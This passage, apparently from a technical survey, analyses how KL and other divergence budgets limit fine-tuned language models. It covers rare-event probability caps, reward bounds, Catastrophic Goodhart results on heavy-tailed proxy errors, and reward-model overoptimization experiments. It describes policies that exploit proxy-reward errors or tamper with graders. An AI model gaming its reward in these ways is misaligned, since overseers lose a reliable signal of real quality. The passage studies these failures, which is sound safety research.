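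Mroueh's proof explains the discrepancy by data processing. The continuous calculation is about ranks, and if many ranks lead to the same response, going from ranks to responses merges outcomes, which can't increase KL. The formula is exact if different responses always have different scores and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a finite set of possible responses can't quite satisfy this. But Beirami and colleagues show that if scores are distinct and no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 that is 480δ. For long free-form answers, the most likely text might have a probability of one in a million, which would put the error below 0.0005 nats, but for short answers the error can be large.

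The error bound assumes distinct scores, so ties need separate treatment. Suppose a checker returns only right or wrong, and the program chooses at random among the top-scoring samples. On a problem that the reference solves half the time, this gives the same KL as the two-output model, at most 0.69 nats, even if every individual response is extremely improbable. A plot of reward against KL for best-of-n with such a checker therefore overstates how far the policy moves from the reference if the KL comes from the formula. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on the probability of the selected response, which came close to the true KL in their numerical tests. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of random trials are consistent with this, but they have no proof. More recent theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment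 with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as an upper bound.

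## What each divergence guarantees about rare events and average reward

Developers usually set a divergence budget to limit something more concrete, such as how often the policy tampers with its grader or how far its average score can move. Every budget discussed so far limits the probability of an event such as tampering, but the limits differ greatly when the event is rare. Limits on the average score also depend on the score's distribution under the reference.

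### The highest probability an event can reach

Suppose an event, meaning any category of response, has probability q under the reference and p under the policy. Merging all responses into two bins, the event and everything else, can't increase a divergence. The two-outcome divergence between p and q must therefore be within the budget, and the cap is the largest p for which it is. No lower cap holds in general, because a policy can reach this one by multiplying the probability of every response in the event by p/q and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q), with p at the cap.

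For TV, the two-outcome divergence is p − q, which gives p ≤ q + TV. For KL, it is the kl(p, q) from the proof of Pinsker's inequality, and the cap is the p above q at which kl(p, q) equals the budget. This p has no simple formula, but bisection finds it quickly. For χ², the two-outcome divergence is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), so p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)χ²). If no response becomes more than M times as likely, then p ≤ Mq.

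To compare the caps, set each budget to the value that the broad shift uses. For an event with q = ½, all four caps are then 0.58, because the broad shift itself raises its first group from 0.50 to 0.58. For an event that the reference produces once in a billion responses, the caps are very different:

| Budget | Cap | Cap at q = 10⁻⁹ | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV = 0.08 | q + TV | 0.08 | 80 million times |
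| KL = 0.0129 | the p at which kl(p, q) = KL | 0.0010 | 1 million times |
| χ² = 0.0256 | q + √(q(1 − q)χ²) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,100 times |
| Largest ratio M = 1.16 | Mq | 1.16 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.16 times |

The rare spike gives its one response a probability of 0.0010, which equals the KL cap. Up to rounding, then, no policy with the broad shift's KL or less can make this event more likely than the rare spike does.

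### Why KL caps a rare event only logarithmically

An event with probability p under the policy and q under the reference contributes p log(p/q) to the two-outcome KL, or log(p/q) nats per occurrence. In the rare-spike example, making the response a thousand times rarer under the reference raises KL by only about half but multiplies χ² by a thousand. Under a fixed KL limit, the policy could then produce that response at most about two-thirds as often.

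With the same budgets as before, the caps change as follows:

| Probability under the reference | KL cap | χ² cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0095 | 0.0061 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0020 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00067 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.000059 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

Between the first row and the fourth, the event becomes a billion times rarer, but the KL cap falls only by a factor of 14. The last row is plausible because a long text can easily be this improbable. A policy with a KL of 0.0129 could produce one such text once in 17,000 responses.

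Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive closed formulas that avoid the bisection. The simplest drops a term that is never negative from kl(p, q) and uses the fact that p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is at least −log 2, which leaves

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/q)

At a KL of 0.0129, the simple formula gives 0.034, which is 34 times too high, because log 2 is much larger than the budget. For small budgets, their bound q + √(KL / log(1/q)), which holds once q is below about 0.135, is slightly better, at 0.025. For large budgets, the simple formula is accurate. At a KL of 5 nats and q = 10⁻⁹, it gives 0.275, and the exact cap is 0.269. This guarantee is weak, since a policy within 5 nats could show a one-in-a-billion behaviour in more than a quarter of its responses. At 20.7 nats, which is log(1/q), there is no cap.

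The formulas can also be solved for the budget that a given guarantee needs. To ensure that an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model stays below one in a million after fine-tuning, a developer would need a KL budget of 0.0000059 nats, about 2,200 times smaller than the KL of the broad shift. A χ² budget of 0.001 gives the same guarantee and is only 26 times smaller than the χ² of the broad shift.

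These bounds are worst cases, and a particular method can stay far below them. Suppose an event has probability q = 10⁻⁹ under the reference model. For best-of-16 sampling, the upper bound on the event's probability is 0.10 from KL, 0.000085 from χ² and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ from the largest probability ratio. Only the last is close to what can happen, because the chance that 16 draws from the reference include the event is at most 16q.

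Gerchinovitz and colleagues use the convexity of the two-outcome KL to show that the KL cap also applies to averages over prompts, with the average p obeying the cap computed from the average q and the average KL. This cap need not hold for each prompt. If the average KL over 1,000 prompts is 0.0129 nats, one prompt might account for all of it, with a KL of 12.9 nats. On that prompt, a one-in-a-billion event could reach a probability of 0.65.

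### Orders between KL and the largest ratio

A Rényi divergence of any order a above 1 gives a cap that falls as a power of q. After merging into two bins, pᵃq^(1−a) is at most E_ref[wᵃ], which equals exp((a − 1)D_a). Solving for p gives

p ≤ (q · e^(D_a))^((a−1)/a)

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) derives this bound from a more general formula. As the Rényi order goes to infinity, the bound becomes Mq. At order 2 it is √(q(1 + χ²)), a looser version of the χ² cap. As the order goes to 1, the exponent goes to zero and the bound becomes p ≤ 1, which is true of any event.

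Rényi divergences of order just above 1 give a tighter cap than KL only when the event is rare enough. The broad shift has a Rényi divergence of 0.0191 at order 1.5, which caps the event's probability under the fine-tuned policy at 0.0010 when q = 10⁻⁹, no better than the KL cap. When q = 10⁻³⁰, the Rényi cap is 10⁻¹⁰, while the KL cap is 0.0002.

*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis et al., 2019) explains the difference through the log-ratio, log w. KL depends only on the mean of log w, whereas Rényi divergences of order greater than 1 depend on all of its moments, and bounds on rare events need those additional moments.

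Relative error is usually what matters for rare events, as Atar and colleagues point out, and even χ² constrains it weakly. A limit on χ² still allows an event with probability q under the reference model to become about √(χ²/q) times more likely, a factor that grows without limit as q shrinks. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) find the same growth in a closely related bound on how fast a rare event's probability changes with a model's parameters, and they call that bound "rather useless". Only a limit on the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities keeps the relative increase within a fixed factor. But Birrell and colleagues consider such a limit untenable in many applications because it rules out any alternative whose tail is heavier than the baseline's. In practice, nobody can check the ratio for every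 possible response from a language model.

There is a compromise that tolerates a few large ratios. For any γ of 1 or more, Sason defines a divergence E_γ as the largest value of p − γq over all events, so every event satisfies

p ≤ γq + E_γ

At γ = 1, E_γ is total variation. Once γ reaches the largest ratio, E_γ is zero and the bound becomes Mq. At γ = 1,000, E_γ is 0 for the broad shift and 0.001 for the rare spike. A developer might want to know this number because it is the most probability the policy could have put on behaviour beyond a thousandfold increase over the reference model.

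### Average scores with a known range

Let f be any score for a response, such as a reward, a length or a measure of harm. An event is the special case where f is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

The KL cap for events, kl(p, q) ≤ KL, also holds when p and q are the two models' average scores, provided each score is between 0 and 1. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 after each response and say that the event occurs when the number falls below the score, the event's probability is the average score. Drawing the number leaves the KL unchanged because the number has the same distribution under both models. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use this argument to prove the result.

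Bounding the average reward directly from the KL can be much tighter than using Pinsker's inequality when the reference model's average reward is near 0 or 1. If the reference solves 1 per cent of a set of problems, a policy with a KL of 0.0129 from the reference can solve at most 3.0 per cent. Pinsker's inequality would only limit it to 9.0 per cent.

For a score that runs from a to b, TV gives

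E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ (b − a) · TV

because TV is the share of probability that has moved, and moving it can raise the score by at most b − a. Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang (2016), in *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*, state the equivalent version for scores between −c and c, with a factor of 2c.

Unless the reward has a known range, a TV budget doesn't limit how far the average reward can move. The rare spike has a TV of 0.001, but if its one response scored a million and all others scored 0, the average would rise by about 1,000. Answer checkers that return 0 or 1 avoid this problem, but Mroueh notes that most learned reward models don't, because their last layer is a linear function with unbounded output.

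### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

KL can limit the average of an unbounded score, provided that very high scores are rare enough under the reference. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality makes this precise. For any function g for which E_ref[e^g] is finite,

E_π[g] ≤ KL + log E_ref[e^g]

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves this bound with Jensen's inequality. Changing the average from the reference to the policy divides by w, so E_ref[e^g] is at least E_π[e^g / w], and can be larger if the policy never gives some of the reference's responses. By Jensen's inequality, log E_π[e^g / w] is at least the policy's average of log(e^g / w), which equals E_π[g] − KL. Adding KL to both sides gives E_π[g] ≤ log E_ref[e^g] + KL.

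The two sides are equal when w is proportional to e^g. When g = r/β, this w gives π_best, the optimal policy of the penalised objective. Multiplying the inequality by β gives E_π[r] − β·KL ≤ β log E_ref[e^(r/β)], so the right-hand side is the highest value the penalised objective can take. If E_ref[e^(r/β)] is infinite, the constant Z in π_best is infinite too, and π_best doesn't exist.

To limit a change in the average score, set g to λ(f − m), where m = E_ref[f] and λ is any positive number:

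E_π[f] − m ≤ ( KL + log E_ref[e^(λ(f − m))] ) / λ

The best λ depends on the score and the budget. *How biased is your model?* (Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with the best λ, this bound can't be improved if one knows only the KL and the distribution of f under the reference. For small enough budgets, a policy with w proportional to e^(λf) reaches the bound.

Applying the inequality to an event recovers the KL caps. Setting g to λ on the event and 0 elsewhere gives p ≤ (KL + log(1 + q(e^λ − 1)))/λ. Choosing λ = log(1/q) gives the earlier simple formula with log(2 − q) in place of log 2. A smaller λ gives a tighter bound when the KL budget is small. With λ = log(KL/q), the bound becomes p ≤ 2·KL / log(KL/q) for any KL above q. For the one-in-a-billion event, this gives 0.0016, compared with the exact cap of 0.0010.

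A simpler formula is available for sub-Gaussian scores, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution. The definition is that, for some constant σ and every λ,

log E_ref[e^(λ(f − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

The bound on the change in the average is then KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is

E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ σ√(2KL)

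*Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) derives the same formula from the discriminant of a quadratic in λ. With σ = 1 and a KL of 0.0128, the average score can rise by at most 0.16. If the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that shifts the whole distribution up by 0.16 has a KL of 0.16²/2 = 0.0128, so it reaches the bound exactly. A score with a range of b − a is sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, and for this σ the formula gives the same limit as TV combined with Pinsker's inequality.

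Mroueh uses this result to explain why, in experiments with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, the reward being optimised rises roughly with the square root of KL. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, no training algorithm can raise its average by more than σ√(2KL). For somewhat heavier tails, close to exponential, Mroueh gives the limit σ√(2KL) + c·KL, where c describes the tail. With σ = c = 1, the additional term raises the limit from 0.16 to 0.17 at a KL of 0.0128 nats, and from 4.5 to 14.5 at 10 nats.

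Mroueh points out that the forward KL limits the change in average score in the same way if the score is sub-Gaussian under the policy rather than the reference model. The forward KL of the rare spike is 0.0010, which for σ = 1 would give a limit of 0.045 instead of 0.16. But this requires knowing the tails of the score under the trained policy, which a developer sets a budget to control.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

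χ² requires much less of the score. Since w − 1 averages to zero under the reference, the change in the average can be written as

E_π[f] − E_ref[f] = E_ref[ (w − 1)(f − m) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 is √χ², and that of f − m is the standard deviation of the score. So, with σ now standing for the standard deviation under the reference,

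E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ σ√χ²

Katsoulakis and colleagues call this bound the Chapman–Robbins inequality. It underlies a theorem on reward hacking that motivates χ² penalties. It holds whenever the variance is finite, and it is exact when w − 1 is proportional to f − m. For an event, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the bound reduces to the χ² cap.

All these bounds agree for the broad shift. Let f be +1 for responses in the first group and −1 for those in the second, so that under the reference its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Under the policy its average is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The TV bound is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, the KL bound is √(2 × 0.0129) = 0.16 and the χ² bound is √0.0256 = 0.16.

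For the rare spike and the same score, the average reward can change by at most 0.002, which is also the TV bound. The KL bound is 0.16 and the χ² bound is 31.6, so χ² is by far the least informative here. KL also gives a tighter bound than χ² in a less artificial example. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 sampling raises the average by 1.77, while the KL bound is 1.92 and the χ² bound is 2.69.

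The ranking reverses if the rare spike's one response scores 31,600 and every other response scores 0. The standard deviation under the reference is still 1, because the reference gives that response only once in a billion times. The policy gives it one time in a thousand, so the average score rises by 31.6, which equals the χ² bound. Using σ = 1 in σ√(2KL) would give 0.16, which is too low by a factor of 200.

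The two σ's are different numbers. The σ in the KL bound is the sub-Gaussian constant, which equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution but is about 4,900 for this score. With that constant, the KL bound is about 790, which is valid but loose. The full Donsker–Varadhan bound, with the best λ, is 31.6.

Katsoulakis and colleagues show that, for a small enough KL, the limit is close to the standard deviation times √(2KL). How small the KL must be depends on the score. For the score in this example, the approximation is good only when the KL is below roughly a billionth of a nat.

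### What must be known about the score

The more strictly a budget treats large ratios, the less it requires of the score:

| Budget | What must be known about f under the reference | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| TV | its range, b − a | change ≤ (b − a) · TV |
| KL | its exponential moments, for example through a sub-Gaussian σ | change ≤ σ√(2KL) |
| χ² | its standard deviation σ | change ≤ σ√χ² |
| Largest ratio M | its average, if f is never negative | policy average ≤ M × reference average |

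Rényi divergences range from KL at order 1 to the log of the largest probability ratio at infinite order. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on the divergence of order a > 1 bounds the average of f under the fine-tuned policy if the average of |f|^(a/(a − 1)) under the reference model is finite. Order 2 needs the second moment, order 1.5 the third and order 1.1 the eleventh. The required moment goes to infinity as the order approaches 1. For KL, finite moments of every order are not enough, because E_ref[e^(λf)] must be finite for some positive λ. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, this expectation is infinite for every positive λ, and no KL limit above zero bounds the average error.

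A developer needs a value for the range, σ or the moments, and may not be able to get one from reference samples. In the example with the score of 31,600, a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly contain only zeros, so the estimated standard deviation would be 0. Exponential moments are even harder to estimate because they depend more on the highest scores. Gourgoulias and colleagues warn that estimating them can take a lot of data, and instead use bounds based on known facts about the score, such as its upper and lower limits.

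A developer can bound a reward by clipping it to a fixed range. A TV or KL budget then limits how far the average clipped reward can rise. Clipping the reward doesn't change how much harm a response can do, so a developer who wants to guarantee a limit on expected harm has to justify a bound on the range or a moment of the harm itself.

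## How a small KL can allow high proxy reward without real improvement

If the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL, while their responses are on average hardly better than the reference model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward U of a response as its true value V plus an error X:

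U = V + X

A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(λt) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every λ > 0. Here P is the probability under the reference model. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Strictly speaking, a reward can't be heavy-tailed if the model has a maximum response length, because there are then finitely many responses and the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

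### Moving a little probability a long way up

Theorem 1 is about distributions of scores and does not yet involve a language model. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL from the first is below ε.

For the proof, let the scores be shifted so that their mean is zero, and let q be the probability of a score above a threshold t, with M < c < t for some number c. The new distribution multiplies the probability of everything above t by one common factor, so that the total there becomes c/t, and scales down everything below t so that the probabilities still sum to 1. This construction reaches the KL cap for a rare event, which here is a score above t.

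Scores above t average more than t, and scores below it average less than zero, so the mean rises by more than (c/t − q) · t, which is c − qt. Since the original mean is finite, qt goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

The KL is the two-outcome kl(c/t, q), which is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). Because the tail is heavy, for any λ > 0, q is larger than e^(−λt) once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) is less than λt, so the KL is less than cλ. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the KL goes to zero as t grows. The argument fails for an exponential tail because log(1/q) then grows in proportion to t, and the KL settles at a positive constant.

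A Pareto distribution makes this concrete. Let P(X > t) = t^(−a) for t ≥ 1, where a is the tail exponent (not a Rényi order). With a = 3 the average score is 1.5. Take c = 10 and t = 10⁴. The reference gives a score above 10,000 once in 10¹² responses, and the policy gives one once in 1,000. Those scores average 15,000, so:

rise in the mean ≈ 0.001 × 15,000 = 15

KL ≈ 0.001 × log(10⁹) − 0.001 = 0.020

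χ² ≈ (10⁻³)² / 10⁻¹² = 10⁶

This is the rare spike example again, now with a reward attached to the spike. For general a, the mean rises by about c·a/(a − 1) for any t, and χ² is about c² · t^(a−2). The next table applies the same construction, with c = 10, to four tails.

| Tail under the reference | Rise in mean | KL at t = 10⁴ | KL at t = 10⁶ | χ² at t = 10⁴ | χ² at t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
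| t^(−1.5) | 30 | 0.0059 | 0.00008 | 1 | 0.1 |
| t^(−3) | 15 | 0.020 | 0.0003 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| e^(−√t) | 10 | 0.092 | 0.0099 | 10³⁷ | 10⁴²⁴ |
| e^(−t) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10⁴³³⁷ | 10⁴³⁴²⁸⁴ |

In the first three rows, KL falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but the gain does not. In the last row, where the tail is exponential, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of KL at either threshold.

χ² behaves differently on either side of a = 2. Above 2 it grows with t, so a χ² budget closes the loophole. The variance is then finite (0.75 at a = 3), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound any policy that raises the mean by 15 must have a χ² of at least 15²/0.75 = 300, no matter how it arranges the probabilities. Below 2 the variance is infinite and χ² falls with t, so the budget fails in the same way as KL. It also fails at a = 2 exactly, though there the policy has to spread the moved probability over many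 thresholds.

A budget on a higher-order Rényi divergence can limit the average reward under heavier tails. For a power law, any order above a/(a − 1) is enough, so the threshold is 1.5 for a = 3 and 3 for a = 1.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a budget at any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for tails like e^(−√t), which are heavy but have finite moments of every order. Their bound includes constants that don't shrink with the budget, so it doesn't guarantee that a small budget keeps the change in reward small.

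### From scores to policies

Theorem 3 extends the result from scores to policies that choose actions, such as a language model choosing tokens. It applies when each action leads to exactly one next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation qualifies because adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text, and the reward model scores only the finished response. The policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the response's score. Responses with equal scores therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the two distributions over responses equals the KL between the two distributions of scores. Conditioning on the text so far then gives the policy's probability for each next token.

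By Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed under the reference, a bound on KL also bounds the policy's average V, and the change in that average goes to zero as KL does (the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives the same result). Together, the theorems imply that if V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average U goes to infinity while their KL goes to zero and their average V returns to the reference's. In the Pareto example, if V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.020 lets the average V rise by at most 0.20, while the proxy rises by 15.

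"Catastrophic" is a slightly misleading word for this result, because the theorem describes wasted optimisation, in which the true value V stays near where it started. If both tails of V are light, it can't fall far. The outcome can be worse if V has a heavy lower tail, for instance because a few responses do enormous damage. Applying Theorem 1 to −V then shows that there are policies with a tiny KL and an arbitrarily bad average V.

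### Light-tailed errors, and why independence matters

Theorem 4 gives the opposite result. If X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U is continuous, then the optimal policy's average V goes to infinity as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero. The result also requires X and V to be independent under the reference, a condition that Kwa and colleagues make clear in their discussion but leave out of the theorem statement.

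Independence matters because of the form of the optimal policy, whose ratio w is proportional to exp(U/β). This equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, and the policy's distribution of V is exactly what it would have been if training had used V as the reward. The error wastes part of the KL, but it doesn't steer the policy away from value. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and X is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1 the optimal policy raises V by 4 and X by 1, at a KL of 2.5 nats, so four-fifths of the gain in reward is real. (For tails that are exactly exponential, the optimal policy stops existing once β is too small, so the clean version of the result needs tails lighter than that.)

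A reward model's error is probably not independent of true value, since the features that make it overrate a response, such as length or a confident tone, are probably related to how good the response is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice, and they show that it isn't enough to assume instead that the error averages zero at every level of true value. In their example, true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of V, and all tails are light, but a very high score almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre response. As the score rises, the average V of such responses tends to 1 (their footnote gives 0, but the calculation doesn't support that), so true value stays bounded however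 high the proxy goes.

The same thing happens on right-or-wrong tasks. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling with a noisy score and finds that an extreme score is explained first by the heaviest tail, then by the largest spread, and only then by actual quality. If wrong answers have the heavier tail, best-of-N comes to choose wrong answers as N grows, even if right answers usually score higher. This can happen even with light-tailed distributions such as the normal, if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the reference model gives both equally often, an answer that scores 6 is about 60 times likelier to be wrong than right.

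Other kinds of limit can have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that samples from the reference until U passes a threshold. If the errors are independent and come from a slightly narrower class of heavy-tailed distributions, and the true value V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V returns to the reference's as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but have tails lighter than any exponential, the average V grows without bound. They checked this by simulating best-of-N sampling, with N up to 65,536 and the usual spread of V set to twice that of X. With normal errors, V kept rising with N. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose at first and began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above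 zero.

### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails of two actual reward models are, using an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat had written. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots, and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate 1/a for a power-law tail.

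Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. For the latter, the Hill estimates never settled at a value, as they should for a power law. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had one outlier and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and over part of the range the Hill estimate was about 0.20, which would mean a tail exponent of 5. The authors give more weight to the test on Llama's texts, which is reasonable because the models people fine-tune don't emit random tokens.

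Sampling says little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs directly. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, changes tokens step by step to raise the score, and people normally use it to find text that gets around a model's safety training. After 1,000 iterations, the best input scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Consider a policy that gives this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama:

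KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026

The paper prints a minus sign in front of both 1,339.70 and 0.3329. With those signs the KL would be negative and the gain would be 0.019, so the reported results of 13.35 and 0.02571 require a base reward of −0.3329.

Either way, the policy gains very little reward for the KL it adds. Keeping only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses also adds 13.35 nats, and if scores are normal it would raise the average by almost five standard deviations. A response with a log-probability of −1,340 adds about 1,340 nats per occurrence, so its score would have to be 1,340 above the average to gain one point per nat. Heavy tails mean that the score grows faster than the improbability, and this search found no such pattern. According to the paper, the search didn't cover the whole space of texts. It also measured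 the KL for one exact text, whereas a policy could spread its probability over every text that uses the same trick, which would require less KL.

More recent work mostly agrees that the tails look light. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that, across various prompts and models, the bulk of the reward distribution is often skewed but the upper tail is close to normal. Zhang and colleagues remark that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to build heavy-tailed rewards artificially for an experiment. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses a much larger set of scores, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. For one combination of dataset and model, it reports that the distributions of extreme-value theory fit reasonably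 well, but some of those distributions are heavy-tailed, so a good fit doesn't show that the tails are light.

Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier, but the same pitfalls apply to reward models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index (the quantity 1/a) by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The classifier's scores also looked very heavy-tailed, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2, only because they pile up just below their maximum of 1. On a scale without a maximum, the index was close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou notes that this second problem doesn't affect the tests of Pythia and Starling, whose scores have no maximum.

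The sample might be too small to rule out a heavy tail. The top 5 per cent of 16,000 responses contains 800 values, and the formula Zhou uses gives an index estimated from them a standard error of about 0.035. A power law with an exponent of 20 has an index of 0.05, so it would be hard to tell from a light tail. Theorem 1 would still apply to it, and with c = 10 and t = 10⁴ the policy's KL divergence from the reference model would be only 0.18 nats. More fundamentally, 16,000 samples describe the tail only down to roughly one response in 16,000, and the Pareto example depends on responses as rare as one in 10¹². The measurements are evidence that today's reward models behave well in the range that people can sample, but conclusions about rarer responses require extrapolation.

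### Bounded rewards, and whether training would find such policies

The simplest objection to applying the theorems is that many rewards are bounded, because they come from an answer checker or because developers clip them. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure, but note that the true reward is heavy-tailed in some tasks. Clipping a trading agent's rewards, for example, would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so it would introduce its own error.

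A second reply is that such policies exist, but training may not reach them. In the Pareto example, the reference produces a score above 10,000 once in 10¹² responses, so a run that samples a few million will almost certainly not produce one. If it did, a score of 15,000 among scores that average 1.5 would be easy to notice in the logs. Kwa and colleagues agree that the low-KL policies are one family among many that perform well, and think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training. In that case, true value might grow as well.

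They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL target. The policy can then use the allowed KL either to improve its responses or to exploit the error more extremely, and exploitation yields more reward once the errors dominate the reward. They present this as an informal argument about a toy model.

In an experiment, they trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proxy reward was the output of a reward model, which they treated as the true value, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5, and they did not clip the rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its completions used "the" a very high number of times, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹.

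So training can find extreme errors when a path of small improvements leads there, as it does here because each extra "the" raises the proxy reward a little. But the error was designed to be exploitable, and the paper doesn't report the KL the run reached. The result is good evidence that a KL target doesn't stop a model from exploiting a heavy-tailed error, but weaker evidence for the pattern in Theorem 1, where the policy looks normal nearly all the time.

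### True reward against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that true reward can fall as KL grows. They optimised a policy against a proxy reward model, and scored its responses with a second "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, restate the curve that fitted reinforcement learning as

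R = d · (A − B log d), with d = √KL

where A and B depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = A/B − 1, and the gain is back to zero at log d = A/B. The best KL is therefore e², or about 7.4, times smaller than the KL at which all the improvement has gone.

This is hard to explain if errors are light-tailed, because true value should then keep rising under Theorem 4. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on true value, so that responses with large errors also tended to be bad. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than open ones.

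Rafailov and colleagues then looked for the same curve in methods with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a coefficient β that limits its distance from the reference. They tested three such methods on summarisation, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, with GPT-4 as the judge. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With large budgets, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula above fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference and its win rate declined soonest, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs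 without reinforcement learning, and the KL at which it starts varies with the model and the method.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers best-of-n and similar samplers, where stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. It gives theoretical conditions under which true reward, plotted against KL, has a single turning point. Other work has tried to improve the reward model instead of limiting the policy's distance from the reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the reward model was trained further to give unfamiliar responses low scores, the policy did better without the penalty. A KL penalty is therefore probably most useful where the reward model overrates unfamiliar responses.

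### A reference model that only imitates the trusted policy

A KL limit can fail even when the reward is bounded. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the reference model can be trusted. Developers trust the people who wrote the training data, at least to avoid certain bad outcomes, but the reference model only imitates those people. A small KL from the policy to the reference model is useful for safety if it also keeps the policy close to those people's behaviour, and in general it doesn't.

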